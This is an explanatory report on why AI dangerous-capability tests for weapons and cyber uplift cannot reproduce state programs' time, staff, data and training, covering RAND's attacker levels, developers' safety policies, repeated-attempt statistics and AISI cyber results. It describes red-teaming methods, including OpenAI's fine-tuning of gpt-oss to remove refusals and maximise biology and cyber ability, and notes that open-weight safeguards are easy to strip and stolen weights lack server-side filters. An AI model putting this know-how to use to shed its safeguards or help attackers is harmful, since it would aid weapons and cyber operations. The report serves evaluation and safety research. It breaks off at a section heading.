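# Why AI evaluators cannot reproduce the resources of state weapons and cyber programs

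## State programs, test teams and the thresholds that mention them

Developers of the most capable AI models test them before release to find out whether a model could help someone build a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or carry out a serious cyberattack. The testers, known as a test team or red team, include the developer's employees and people from outside firms, universities or government bodies. The strongest users they have to consider are state programs, which are long-term government efforts to build weapons or conduct cyber operations, with their own staff, budgets and facilities.

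State programs are far larger than the teams that test AI models. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report from the US research organization RAND, estimate that a top-priority cyber operation by one of the most capable states takes roughly 1,000 specialists working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. In a test from March 2026, researchers from Scale AI, SecureBio, the University of Oxford and UC Berkeley gave one group of novices several AI models and a similar group only internet search, and set both groups the same kind of biosecurity knowledge tasks. The novices with the models were about four times as accurate, according to Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University. This result is much stronger evidence about novices than about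 an organization that already employs virologists.

The mismatch limits what developers can conclude from their tests. In February 2026, according to Zhang, the developer Anthropic acknowledged that even after extensive testing it could not confidently rule out that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. Showing that a model lacks an ability is harder than showing that it has one, which takes only one convincing demonstration. David Krueger, a professor of machine learning at the Canadian institute Mila, told a committee of Canada's House of Commons the same month that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe.

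### How developers test for dangerous abilities

Zhang groups the tests into automated assessments, expert red-teaming and uplift trials. In an automated assessment, a model answers a fixed set of questions or works through multi-step tasks with little human supervision. LAB-Bench contains more than 2,400 multiple-choice questions on biology research, and the Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions that PhD-level virologists wrote about laboratory problems. Testers can repeat these assessments exactly and cover many topics, so they are good for comparing models. They are poor at imitating how a person works with a model for months, fails, and comes back with a better question.

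High scores on such sets are also hard to translate into risk from a particular actor. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights (the learned numbers that make it work) anyone can download, OpenAI tested several models on laboratory troubleshooting and on tacit knowledge, the skill people learn from practice and colleagues rather than written instructions. The best models scored within five percentage points of OpenAI's estimate of human expert performance. A model that good could matter a great deal to a novice without an expert to ask, but a state program already has experts on staff.

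In expert red-teaming, specialists take the adversary's place. They ask the model to plan experiments, tell promising ideas from poor ones, or act as a laboratory assistant, and then judge how much it helped. Anthropic's red-teaming of Claude Opus 4.6 suggested that the model multiplies a researcher's effort but does not produce truly novel insights. Zhang cautions that such findings depend heavily on who the experts are and what resources they have. A small panel of biologists can report how much the model helped them, but not whether a department of a hundred would have found more uses for it.

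An uplift trial is the closest of these methods to a clinical trial, with one group working with the model and a control group working without it. Uplift is how much better an actor does with the model than without it, and the actor's performance without it is the baseline. If a group scores B without the model and A with it, testers can report the uplift as the difference A − B or as the ratio A/B, and the choice affects how large the gain looks. In an invented example, novices who go from 10% to 40% have gained 30 points and quadrupled their score, while specialists who start at 80% can gain at most 20 points, a ratio of 1.25. The model may still matter as much to the specialists, because the last 20 points may be the part of the work that was holding them up. Results are also hard to compare across laboratories because, as Zhang puts it, each change is measured "against a different zero."

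All of these are bounded tests, with fixed limits on time, money, people, tools and attempts. How much ability a test uncovers within those limits depends on elicitation, the work of getting a model to show its full ability through prompting, tools, repeated attempts or fine-tuning (further training of an existing model on chosen data or tasks). Even the number of attempts can change the verdict. Evaluators often report the chance of at least one success in k tries, written pass@k. If a model succeeds on a single try with probability p, and the tries are independent,

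pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a model has a 2% chance of success on each try, its chance of succeeding at least once is about 10% in five tries and about 87% in a hundred. Zhang asks which number better fits the actor's time and money. For a patient, well-funded actor it is plainly the larger, provided the actor can recognize a success. The UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, found a related effect in cyber tasks, where models succeeded more often when testers let them process and generate more text. Zhang concludes that earlier tests with small budgets underestimated what an attacker could get from a model.

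### RAND's five levels of attacker

A test team needs some idea of the actor it stands in for to decide how much elicitation is enough. The most detailed public scale for describing such actors comes from computer security. RAND (2024) developed it for a report on how AI companies could protect their model weights from theft, using interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. The scale sorts operations into five levels of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint the definitions in full.

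An OC1 operation, the lowest on the scale, is an amateur attempt by one person with limited professional expertise in information security. That person spends several days and up to $1,000, starting with no infrastructure and no access to the target. An OC5 operation, the highest, is comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of anything public, working for years with up to $1 billion. They also have infrastructure that a state has built over decades, legal cover, and the ability to intercept communications.

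OC4, the level just below the top, means an operation by about 100 people from several professions, including human intelligence, working for a year with up to $10 million. Under RAND's definition, such operations are routine for a leading cyber power, which can carry out more than 100 of them a year. To match even an ordinary state operation, a test team would need about 100 people and a year.

These budgets cover a single operation, and the programs behind them are far larger. In 2020 the US Department of Defense allocated at least $3.7 billion to cyber operations and another $2.6 billion to training. RAND notes that outsiders often judge an attack by what it would cost to develop from scratch, but a state that already owns the tools and will use them again pays only the marginal cost. An AI test team that estimates a task's cost from scratch will likewise overstate how hard the task is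 for such a state.

The scale has limits as a guide to AI tests. It describes people who break into computer networks and does not cover weapons laboratories. RAND also presents the levels as points on a continuum, with each level including the capacities of those below it. The interviewed experts agreed much more about OC1 to OC3 than about OC4 and OC5, as one would expect if the strongest operations mostly stay secret. Many of the national security specialists among them said that the vast majority of the top state attacks they knew of had never become public.

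### The actors in developers' policies

Many AI developers specify the actor they are worried about in a frontier safety policy, a type of document that became an industry norm after a summit in Seoul in May 2024. These policies center on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the developer has said it will add safeguards or restrict the model. A company might limit access to verified users at a lower threshold and withhold the model from public release at a high one. According to Zhang, Anthropic did not release its Mythos model publicly because of cybersecurity concerns.

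Zhang read the policies of the twelve developers that had published one by 21 April 2026 and extracted every phrase that describes a threat actor. Developers revise these documents often, so the wording in the table comes from the version listed and may since have changed.

| Developer and policy version | Actors named for chemical, biological and similar weapons | Actors named for cyberattacks |
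|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2.0 (April 2025) | Novices with a basic relevant technical background; experts; non-state actors; terrorists | "Unilateral actors"; professional hackers |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 (September 2025) | Low to medium resourced actors | "Well-resourced state actors" |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.1 (April 2026) | Known weapons: people with basic technical backgrounds, individuals and small teams. Novel weapons: moderately resourced teams with expert backing; well-resourced and well-staffed actors | None |
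| Meta, Advanced AI Scaling Framework 2.0 (April 2026) | Small cells of low or moderate skill; high-skilled actors; "a group with extensive resources" | None, though the yardstick is work that takes expert teams a month or more |

Among the other eight developers, Amazon describes someone who is not a subject-matter expert, and G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, describes an individual with only introductory biology experience. Microsoft covers a wider range, from low-skilled attackers to "a well-resourced and expert actor" in cyber. Magic, a small developer, gives the most exact description, a talented undergraduate-level attacker with three months and $1 million of computing. Cohere, NAVER, Nvidia and xAI describe no actor in either domain.

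Only Google DeepMind uses the word "state" for an actor it is concerned about, and only for cyber. Zhang's survey shows that the company mentions states, but not how much its cyber threshold depends on them, because the survey collects descriptions of actors without the full text of each threshold. For weapons, Anthropic comes closest to mentioning states. The wording of CB-2, its threshold for help with novel chemical or biological weapons, has changed over time, but the actors it describes are expert teams with substantial resources. Anthropic also refers to the strongest plausible actors outside any credible governance regime, a description that could fit some governments.

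There is a reasonable case for building thresholds around novices, who have the most to learn from a model and greatly outnumber governments. Google DeepMind judges in its policy that low to medium resourced actors are likely to gain most in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear matters. The case is weaker if the question is who could do the most harm with a small gain, because, as Zhang notes, an actor with deep expertise needs only marginal help to carry out complex operations. A developer that tests for novice uplift and finds little has learned something useful about novices, but has not tested whether a small gain would let an expert actor do serious harm.

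Zhang finds that most policies do not define what makes an actor "well-resourced" or an expert. Several of the same companies promise realistic tests. OpenAI aims to approximate the high end of the elicitation that attackers would attempt, and Microsoft wants the effort extrapolated to the resources that actors have. Unless a company states the size, budget and duration of the attacker's effort it has in mind, outside readers cannot check whether it kept its promise. The gap is widest among developers that let anyone download their models, and Zhang names MiniMax and DeepSeek as firms that have largely published no such descriptions. A state that obtains a model's weights can fine-tune the model where the developer cannot observe it.

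### Six attributes of an actor

Zhang proposes that developers describe the actor by six attributes before they design the test, much as medical researchers register a trial before they see its data. Technical sophistication is what the actor can do with AI models, from typing prompts to altering the weights to extending what the field thinks possible. Prior domain knowledge is the expertise the actor has without AI in weapons-relevant science or hacking. Organizational capacity concerns how people work together, ranging from a lone individual to an institution that keeps its knowledge when members leave. Operational infrastructure is the physical and digital assets the actor can already use, and financial capacity is the money it could spend to acquire more. Time horizon is how long the actor will pursue the goal, including preparation.

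A profile lists a tier for each attribute, with four tiers for infrastructure and five for each of the others. One of Zhang's worked examples is a radicalized graduate researcher who has months to spend, real training in microbiology, access to a university laboratory and almost no money. The other is a criminal group of five with decent AI skills, moderate funds and about a week. A phrase like "moderately capable actor" would cover both, but the researcher calls for planning tasks with trained biologists as participants, and the group calls for knowledge questions over several sessions. Zhang argues that companies with different worries can share the scheme because it doesn't require them to agree about whom to fear, and it reveals disagreements that incomparable results would otherwise obscure. That seems right, and filling in six boxes takes a developer little effort.

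The scheme is much less help at the upper end, where three of its six attributes stop separating actors at about the level where state programs begin. The top tiers for money, time and people start at $10 million, six months and 100 members. RAND's OC4, the ordinary state operation, is right at the threshold for money and people. OC5 has a hundred times the budget and ten times the staff but falls in the same top tiers, as does a large criminal organization. Zhang puts the ransomware group Conti, which reportedly spent about $6 million in a year on salaries, tools and services, one money tier below the top, so a somewhat richer gang would share a tier with a national weapons program. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult behind the 1995 sarin attack, is already in the top money tier because its chemical program cost about $69 million in 2026 dollars. The infrastructure attribute separates these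 actors a little better, since its top tier requires large, sustained facilities such as high-containment laboratories or computing on the scale of the leading AI companies.

The cause is that governments do not publish data on their secret programs comparable to the data Zhang used. He set the money tiers partly from a study of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000. For time, he used US terrorism cases, 98% of which ended within three years, and data on how long intruders stay in a network before they are detected, a median of 14 days in 2025. Zhang acknowledges that the evidence for expensive operations is thin and calls the highest money tier a preliminary attempt.

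### Whether elicitation matches the actor

Once a developer names an actor, it has to test as hard as that actor would try. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, as part of a wider assessment for SaferAI, a research organization. They scored the policies of the same twelve developers on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

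One criterion that bears directly on state programs is whether a developer justifies its elicitation as thorough enough to match the efforts of potential threat actors, for instance by testing a fine-tuned version of the model or one without its safety refusals, and by stating how much computing went into the fine-tuning. OpenAI scored 90%, Anthropic and Microsoft 75%, G42, Google DeepMind and Meta 50%, and Amazon 25%. Cohere, Magic, NAVER, Nvidia and xAI scored zero. Zhang found no actor in the policies of four of these five, which makes sense because a developer cannot match the effort of someone it has not described. The fifth, Magic, describes the most precise attacker in the survey, with three months and $1 million, but does not explain how its testers would equal those resources.

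OpenAI scored 90% for a good account of how it would match the actors it has in mind, which on the weapons side are novices, experts and terrorists. The score does not show that the company could match a government. The scores also measure what companies wrote, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that documents may not reflect practice. They list two other limits: they assessed whether commitments were present rather than how good they were, and scoring involves judgment. The study also discloses that SaferAI helped G42 write its policy. Companies also revise their policies, and the study uses version 2.2 of Anthropic's, while Zhang quotes version 3.1.

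Seven of the twelve companies scored 10% or less on whether they account for what fine-tuning, added tools and similar improvements could do to a model after testing, and the best, Anthropic and Microsoft, scored only 50%. No company scored above 25% on letting independent outsiders review its testing methods. State programs are well placed to do custom training, so the first weakness matters more for threats from states than from novices.

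Money and headcount matter to a weapons or cyber program mostly because of what they make possible, so a test team that knows only an adversary's budget does not know what to imitate. Six resources describe the difference between a state program and a test team more usefully. Five have some counterpart in Zhang's scheme. The sixth, intelligence support, does not, although RAND's definitions of OC4 and OC5 include legal cover and intercepted communications.

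| Resource | What a state program can have | What a bounded test has | Nearest attribute in Zhang's scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Years, with room to fail and start again | A fixed period, sometimes a single session | Time horizon |
| Training | Models fine-tuned, or built from scratch, for the program's own tasks | The developer's model, with whatever further training the schedule allows | Technical sophistication |
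| Data | Private records, restricted code and results of earlier work | Public material and what the developer or its partners hold | Operational infrastructure, in part |
| Staff | Hundreds of specialists who pass on what they learn | A panel of experts or a group of recruited participants | Prior domain knowledge; organizational capacity |
| Laboratories | Purpose-built facilities under the program's control | Written tasks, simulations or limited laboratory work | Operational infrastructure |
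| Intelligence | Human sources, intercepted communications and legal cover | Simulated targets and public information | None |

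## Years of effort against days of testing

A test team has days or weeks to find out what a model can do, while a state program can keep trying for years. The extra time matters most when success is rare. By the pass@k formula, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n,

where p is the chance of success on each attempt and no attempt affects the next. If p is 0.5%, ten attempts all fail about 95% of the time, so a team that tries ten times will most likely see nothing. A program that makes 1,000 attempts at the same task with the same model succeeds at least once about 99% of the time. If one attempt takes a group of people a week, 20 groups can make 1,000 attempts in under a year.

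### What ten failures rule out

The formula also shows that a test with no successes is limited evidence. By convention, a team can rule out a success rate if a model with that rate would have less than a 5% chance of failing every attempt. For ten attempts, the cut-off solves (1 − p)^10 = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or about 26%. A team that sees ten failures can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the success rate is below about 26%. A model that succeeded one time in five would still fail ten times in a row in about 11% of tests.

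| Attempts, all failed | Success rates the test rules out (95% confidence) | Chance that this many attempts would include a success if p is 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Above 26% | 5% |
| 100 | Above 3% | 39% |
| 600 | Above 0.5% | 95% |
| 1,000 | Above 0.3% | 99% |

With more than a few dozen test attempts, the cut-off is close to 3 divided by the number of attempts. Brute-force testing is therefore a poor way to show that a persistent actor is unlikely to succeed. To be 95% confident that an actor with N attempts has less than a 5% chance of success, a team needs about 58 × N attempts of its own, all unsuccessful. That is nearly 600 for an actor with ten attempts and more than 58,000 for one with 1,000.

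Testers can try to forecast rare successes without running every attempt. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by researchers at Anthropic, assigns each prompt i a probability p_i of producing a harmful answer, so the chance of at least one such answer from n prompts is 1 − (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2)...(1 − p_n). Most of the risk usually comes from the few prompts with the highest probabilities. The researchers estimated each prompt's probability, even when the model normally handled the prompt safely, and used the ten highest to project how the maximum would grow with more prompts. When they forecast the risk at 90,000 prompts from 900, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

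That is useful for a company that expects billions of ordinary queries, but less useful for assessing the threat from a state. The method assumes that later prompts resemble the tested ones, and the misuse forecasts cover adversaries who do not adapt. A state program that can work for years will change its approach when something fails.

### Attempts that fail for the same reason

Real attempts are rarely independent, and figures OpenAI published at the launch of GPT-6 Astra show how much this can matter. On SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out what a program does without its source code, the older GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of tasks in one attempt and 68.7% within four. If each attempt had an independent 55.9% chance of solving any given task, four attempts would have solved about 96%. Astra went from 88.0% to 99.2%, much closer to what independence predicts.

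The older model's shortfall makes sense if it could solve some tasks nearly every time and others almost never, because repetition helps only with the tasks in between. A team that watches a model fail a task ten times can't tell whether the model has a 0.5% chance of success per attempt or no chance at all. If the two possibilities are equally likely at the start, a program that makes 1,000 attempts has about a 50% chance of success, compared with 99% if the rate were known to be 0.5%.

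A state program also benefits from people's ability to learn from failure. Suppose it learns enough from its first 100 attempts to raise its success rate from 0.5% to 5%. Another 60 attempts then give it a 95% chance of success, while an actor that learned nothing would need about 600. Models are not very good at this kind of learning on their own. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, let models keep submitting answers to hard problems without telling them whether they were right. In mathematics, medicine and one set of software tasks, between 92% and 100% of the runs ended with budget left over because the model kept giving essentially the same answer. An engineer who noticed this could steer the model toward a different approach, and a state program has plenty of engineers to do so.

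### Larger budgets for a single attempt

Test teams also usually limit the length of an attempt by capping the number of tokens, the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes. In March 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and Irregular, a company that tests the cyber abilities of AI models, reported results from raising those caps to 10 to 50 times the usual level. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, each doubling of the budget in AISI's tests raised the success rate by about the same amount. Models solved about 8% of the tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Older models gained less from the larger budgets.

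AISI has since measured the effect by the length of the longest tasks a model completes 80% of the time, counted in the time a skilled person would need. For the best models, AISI's *More compute, more capability* puts this at roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. The 14-hour figure is rough because the longest task in the set takes an expert about 12 hours. AISI also found that the tokens a model needs grow nearly in proportion to the human time a task takes, from thousands for a minute's work to millions for an hour's and billions for a week's. A fixed token cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and these most resemble a state operation.

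AISI's most demanding tests are multi-step attacks on simulated networks. One of them, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026 an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. No model AISI tested had finished with a budget below 30 million tokens, and Mythos Preview was still improving at the limit of 100 million. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the model finished in 6 of 10 attempts.

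By June some models did appear to have levelled off. McFadyen and her colleagues, most of whom work at AISI, measured how steeply each model's score was still rising at the token limit:

slope at the limit = [score at the limit − score at half the limit] / log₁₀(2).

The result is the percentage points gained per tenfold increase in tokens, and anything below 1 counted as a plateau. On The Last Ones, the scores of three of the five models were still rising at 100 million tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest, had levelled off, apparently because it could not complete the later steps. The newer version of Mythos Preview had also levelled off, but at a high average score. On AISI's 71 shorter cyber tasks, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens.

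The Mythos Preview plateau is weak evidence of a ceiling. Each model had five runs at the 32 steps, so one extra step in one run would have raised the average by about 0.6 points. A plateau is defined as a gain of at most 0.3 points between 50 million and 100 million tokens, so no run got any further in the second half of its budget. But five runs without late progress rule out only a chance of late progress above about 45% per run, and they rule out less if some runs had already finished. AISI wrote in May that performance would probably keep improving beyond 100 million tokens.

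Test teams can afford larger budgets on a single task. At 50 million tokens, an attempt at one of AISI's shorter tasks cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. A thousand attempts would cost about $10,000, and the $10 million that RAND assigns to an ordinary state operation would pay for a million. But the test team doesn't know which task the adversary cares about. A thousand attempts at each of the 71 tasks would cost about $710,000, and the team would have to pay again for the next model.

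AISI and Irregular suggest choosing a token budget by the cost per success, meaning the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This cost falls as the budget grows, then rises once the extra tokens mostly prolong runs in which the model has already made a fatal mistake. Stopping near the lowest point makes sense for a laboratory with limited money, but a government that wants one particular success badly enough has no reason to stop there. Tests run on a budget chosen this way may therefore understate what a government could achieve.

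Many short attempts cannot always replace one long attempt with the same total budget. McFadyen and colleagues compared a single long run with ten runs of a tenth of the tokens each. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions, the ten short runs raised the solve rate from 42% to 61%. On FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems that models work on with code, the rate rose only from 62.5% to 65.3%, and three of the newest models did worse with the short runs. An actor who works on one hard problem for months may therefore gain more from letting a model continue than a count of attempts would suggest.

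### Slow failures and exposed failures

Repeated attempts help only an actor who can recognize a success. At p = 0.5%, 1,000 attempts produce about five good results and 995 bad ones. If the actor's check wrongly passes 1% of the bad results, about ten get through, and two-thirds of the results that pass are wrong. A better check is often easy in software, since the user can run the program and see what happens.

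McFadyen and her colleagues measured the value of such a check by telling models, in some runs, whether each answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting added 25 points with this feedback and 9 points without it. The feedback made no significant difference on FrontierMath or on a set of command-line tasks, where models can run code to check their own work. On medical questions, the models sometimes replaced a good answer with a worse one. Larger token budgets barely helped there, and every model levelled off within its usual budget. AISI concludes that extra computing helps most where a model can check its own work, and little where feedback is weak or absent.

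None of these tests involved a laboratory, but the same reasoning suggests that repetition would help less in one. An experiment can take weeks and use up materials, and a failed one may not reveal what went wrong. If one attempt takes a month, 1,000 attempts in sequence take 83 years. Fifty teams working in parallel could finish in 20 months, but each would need its own trained people and equipment. Slow experiments therefore favor states over small groups, because few others can pay for fifty teams.

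In a cyber operation, a failed attempt may be quick but can alert the target. Suppose that each failure has a probability d of exposing the operation and ending it. Every attempt then ends in success, in exposure, or in neither, in which case the program tries again. The chance that it ever succeeds, however long it continues, is

p / [p + (1 − p) × d].

With p at 0.5% and d at 1%, the program's chance of success is about one in three, even with unlimited time. If it reduces d to 0.1% by being more careful, its chance rises to 83%. The Last Ones cannot be used to estimate d, because the simulated network had no active defenders and setting off alerts carried no penalty. AISI therefore says it cannot tell whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems.

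Against some targets, p may be zero for now. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) reported that the model could consistently find and exploit serious weaknesses across a range of targets, but that the abilities Irregular observed did not extend to successful attacks on fully hardened ones. If p is zero for those targets, a thousand attempts will fail just as ten would, until the program finds a way to raise p.

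### Volt Typhoon

The clearest public example of how patient states can be is Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that US agencies say the Chinese government sponsors. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, CISA (2024), and its partners assess that the group is trying to gain footholds in the networks of American critical infrastructure, so that it could disrupt or destroy systems in a major crisis or conflict with the United States. The US agencies had seen signs that the group kept its access to some victims' networks for at least five years, according to *PRC state-sponsored actors compromise and maintain persistent access to U.S. critical infrastructure*, a joint advisory from February 2024 that Australia's cyber security centre also published. The group studies each organization extensively before it breaks in, adapts its methods to the target, and takes care to stay hidden.

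Five years is about 130 times the median time that intruders went undetected in 2025, and waiting is part of the work for a group like this. AISI's simulated attacks end when a model completes the last step or runs out of tokens, so a high score shows that a model can get through a network, but not that it could help someone stay there unnoticed for years.

Volt Typhoon, however, is evidence about the baseline without AI. Access that had lasted five years by early 2024 began no later than early 2019, before the current generation of AI models existed. A test of state-level uplift would have to measure what a model adds for people who can already gain and keep such access. A model might save them staff, let them cover more targets or shorten their preparation, and a test that records only whether an attack succeeds would miss all three.

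### RAND's seven-week planning exercise

One of the better-known early biological tests gave its participants much more time than a question set does, but still very little by the standards of a state. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, a RAND study, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) asked 12 teams of three researchers to play malicious non-state actors and plan a biological attack. In each of four scenarios, one team had only the internet, and two teams also had one of two language models from the summer of 2023. The teams had seven weeks, and each person could work at most 80 hours. Eight experts in biology and security then scored the plans from 1 to 9.

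Plans written with a model scored 3.30 on average, and plans written without one scored 3.52. The difference was not statistically significant: if the models made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur 64% of the time (p = 0.64). No plan was good enough to serve as the basis for an effective attack. RAND concluded that planning such an attack was beyond the models of the time.

The result does not rule out a moderate benefit from using a model, because the reported figures imply a 95% confidence interval from about 1.2 points worse to 0.8 points better. Differences between teams mattered more than access to a model. Two additional teams that had a model but little background in biology scored lowest and third-lowest of all 15. A third additional team, with a lot of experience of language models but none in biology, scored highest, and the researchers attributed its success to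 careful reading of published research rather than to the model. That team's plan also skipped the final round of discussion, which had lowered the other scores by more than half a point on average. RAND cautioned that the participants may have lacked the expertise to imitate real attackers and that it had not measured how far the models were from being useful.

The limits on effort are a larger problem for judging state programs than the statistics are. Each team had 240 hours of work, which a program with 100 people would complete in about two and a half hours. The teams wrote plans but did no laboratory work, where RAND expected the harder problems to appear. The scenarios also described non-state actors. The closest to a government was a private military company supporting an adversary's conventional campaign.

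A later test of much stronger models, the March 2026 biosecurity trial, was less reassuring. Novices with AI models did far better than novices with only internet search. But they were answering questions rather than writing a plan over several weeks, so the trial does not show how RAND's teams would do with today's models. RAND's finding is best read as a result about 2023 models used by small teams with 80 hours each.

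## Custom training and private data

A state program can keep trying for years, which also gives it time to change the model. With a copy of the weights, it can fine-tune the model for its own tasks, train away the refusals the developer built in, connect the model to its own software and instruments, and give it unpublished records to work with. A test team can do some of this, but only within its schedule and with the data it has.

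Private records can reach a model through retrieval or fine-tuning. The Hindustan Times' *How spy agencies are experimenting with the newest AI models* reports that British intelligence agencies use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search program finds reliable documents and passes them to the model along with the question. The model reads the documents, but its weights stay the same. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so the model can apply patterns from thousands of records without having them in the prompt. Retrieval works with any model that runs on a secure server, while fine-tuning requires either the weights or a supplier willing to do the training.

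### Four routes to a model

| Route | What the state gets | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight release | A complete copy that the developer cannot monitor | The best open models trail the best closed ones |
| Theft | A complete copy of a closed model | The operation is difficult, and the thief may lack the developer's training software and staff |
| Domestic development | Control over the data and training from the start | Chips, money and researchers on the scale of a leading developer |
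| Government contract | A leading model, adapted with the developer's help | The state needs a willing supplier, which may want a say in how it uses the model |

Downloading an open-weight model is the easiest route, and open models tend to trail the best closed ones by only several months, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that users can remove an open model's safeguards much more easily than a closed model's and can tune the open model for harmful purposes. They may also be able to study it to find weaknesses in similar closed models.

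Theft could give a state a more capable model than any it can download, including one the developer has decided not to release. The stolen file would not include the account checks, monitoring and filters that run on the developer's servers. If a developer judges a model safe to offer because of those protections, it has not shown that a stolen copy would be safe.

A government that relies on domestic development may never give outside testers access to the model. France's military AI agency partners with the French developer Mistral. The Hindustan Times quotes Philip Reiner, of the Institute for Security and Technology, on how little outsiders know about China's military and intelligence use of DeepSeek. Tests by American developers provide almost no information about such models, except as a guide to what models of similar general ability can do.

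### OpenAI's worst-case training of gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI made the fullest public attempt so far to imitate an attacker who controls a model. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) assumes an adversary with technical skill, strong training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialized data, and a seven-figure computing budget. This adversary could not build a comparable model from scratch but could do a lot of further training on an existing one. The researchers first trained a nearly finished version of gpt-oss until it almost never refused requests, with little loss of general ability. They then used OpenAI's best internal training techniques to make it as capable as possible in biology and, separately, in cyber.

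The biology version learned to use a web browser and trained on public, internal and synthetic question sets. The cyber version trained on 264 competition-style hacking puzzles, and the researchers held back the professional-level puzzles for the final test. They also tested it on five cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks.

In biology, the researchers compared the result with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and with a version of OpenAI's closed model o3 that did not refuse. In cyber, they compared it only with the ordinary o3, which rarely refused such tasks.

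| Test | Human yardstick | Result for the fine-tuned gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting (multiple choice) | 80%, from the most common expert answers | One point above o3 and comparable to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published laboratory protocols | 54%, the 80th percentile of experts | Below the experts and o3, slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| Long written answers on biological threats | About 20% | Above the experts, below o3, and within noise of the open models |
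| Finding errors in unpublished protocols | 80th percentile of 12 PhD biologists | Below o3, significantly above the open models |
| Four tests by SecureBio, on average | Not compared | Similar to o3, and 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 with a browser |
| Professional hacking puzzles | None | Within the margin of error of the original gpt-oss, below o3 |
| Five cyber ranges | None, though the researchers expected a professional to solve them all | 0% without hints, the same as every other model |

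The biology scores rose substantially, partly because the model no longer refused to answer. Cyber training helped much less. The original gpt-oss had never refused the cyber tasks, so removing refusals could not raise its scores. The browser also helped little, since the model ignored it 74% of the time and found something helpful with it only 4% of the time. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as wasting time on slow commands or abandoning a promising approach too early. Other attempts to improve the model's performance added at most four percentage points.

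Wallace and colleagues also estimated what a persistent attacker could achieve by repeating attempts. They used a version of the pass@k formula that allows attempts to fail together:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α).

Here k attempts count as k^α independent ones. If α is 1, this is the ordinary formula. If α were 0.5, 367 attempts would count as only about 19 independent ones. The researchers estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts to reach 75% on the professional puzzles. They thought a well-resourced actor could make that many attempts offline, for example when searching public code for weaknesses, but that needing so many would probably deter someone trying to stay hidden on a live system. They called the estimate naive, and it depends on the curve holding far beyond a handful of attempts.

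OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach the "High" threshold in either domain. Much of the argument rests on a comparison with o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below High and which mostly outscored the fine-tuned gpt-oss. The researchers also judged that the release would add little to what people could do with existing open models. They had not fine-tuned those models, so they probably understated what an attacker could already get from them.

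OpenAI's High threshold is hard to apply to state programs because, in biology, it is defined as giving novices meaningful help to create known biological threats. OpenAI therefore simulated an attacker with millions of dollars, then assessed whether the resulting model would be dangerous in the hands of a beginner. That is a sensible way to decide whether to publish weights that beginners will download, but a government with its own virologists could gain from a model far below the threshold, or gain nothing from one far above it.

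The study also lacked several things that a state would have:

- **Data.** The researchers described their training sets as relatively small and incomplete. They had plenty of cryptography puzzles but no examples of real, previously unknown software flaws, which a state's cyber agency may keep in quantity.
- **Computing.** A seven-figure budget is at least $1 million and less than $10 million. The $1 billion that RAND allows for a top-level operation is more than 100 times as much, and a state could also pay for the broader early training that the study ruled out.
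- **Feedback from the real world.** The model learned from questions and puzzles with known answers, while a state laboratory could run the experiment a model suggests and train on the outcome. A cyber unit could do the same with the results of its operations.
- **Years of iteration.** OpenAI was preparing a release. A program can study where one version fails, collect data on that weakness, and train again, for as long as it has funds.

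OpenAI had one advantage over most governments in its own training methods and the people who developed them, so a state with the same data and budget would probably have done worse. The study is therefore a good estimate of what skilled trainers can do with a modest amount of mostly ordinary data, but a much weaker estimate of what a state program could do with its own archives.

### Stronger open models in 2026

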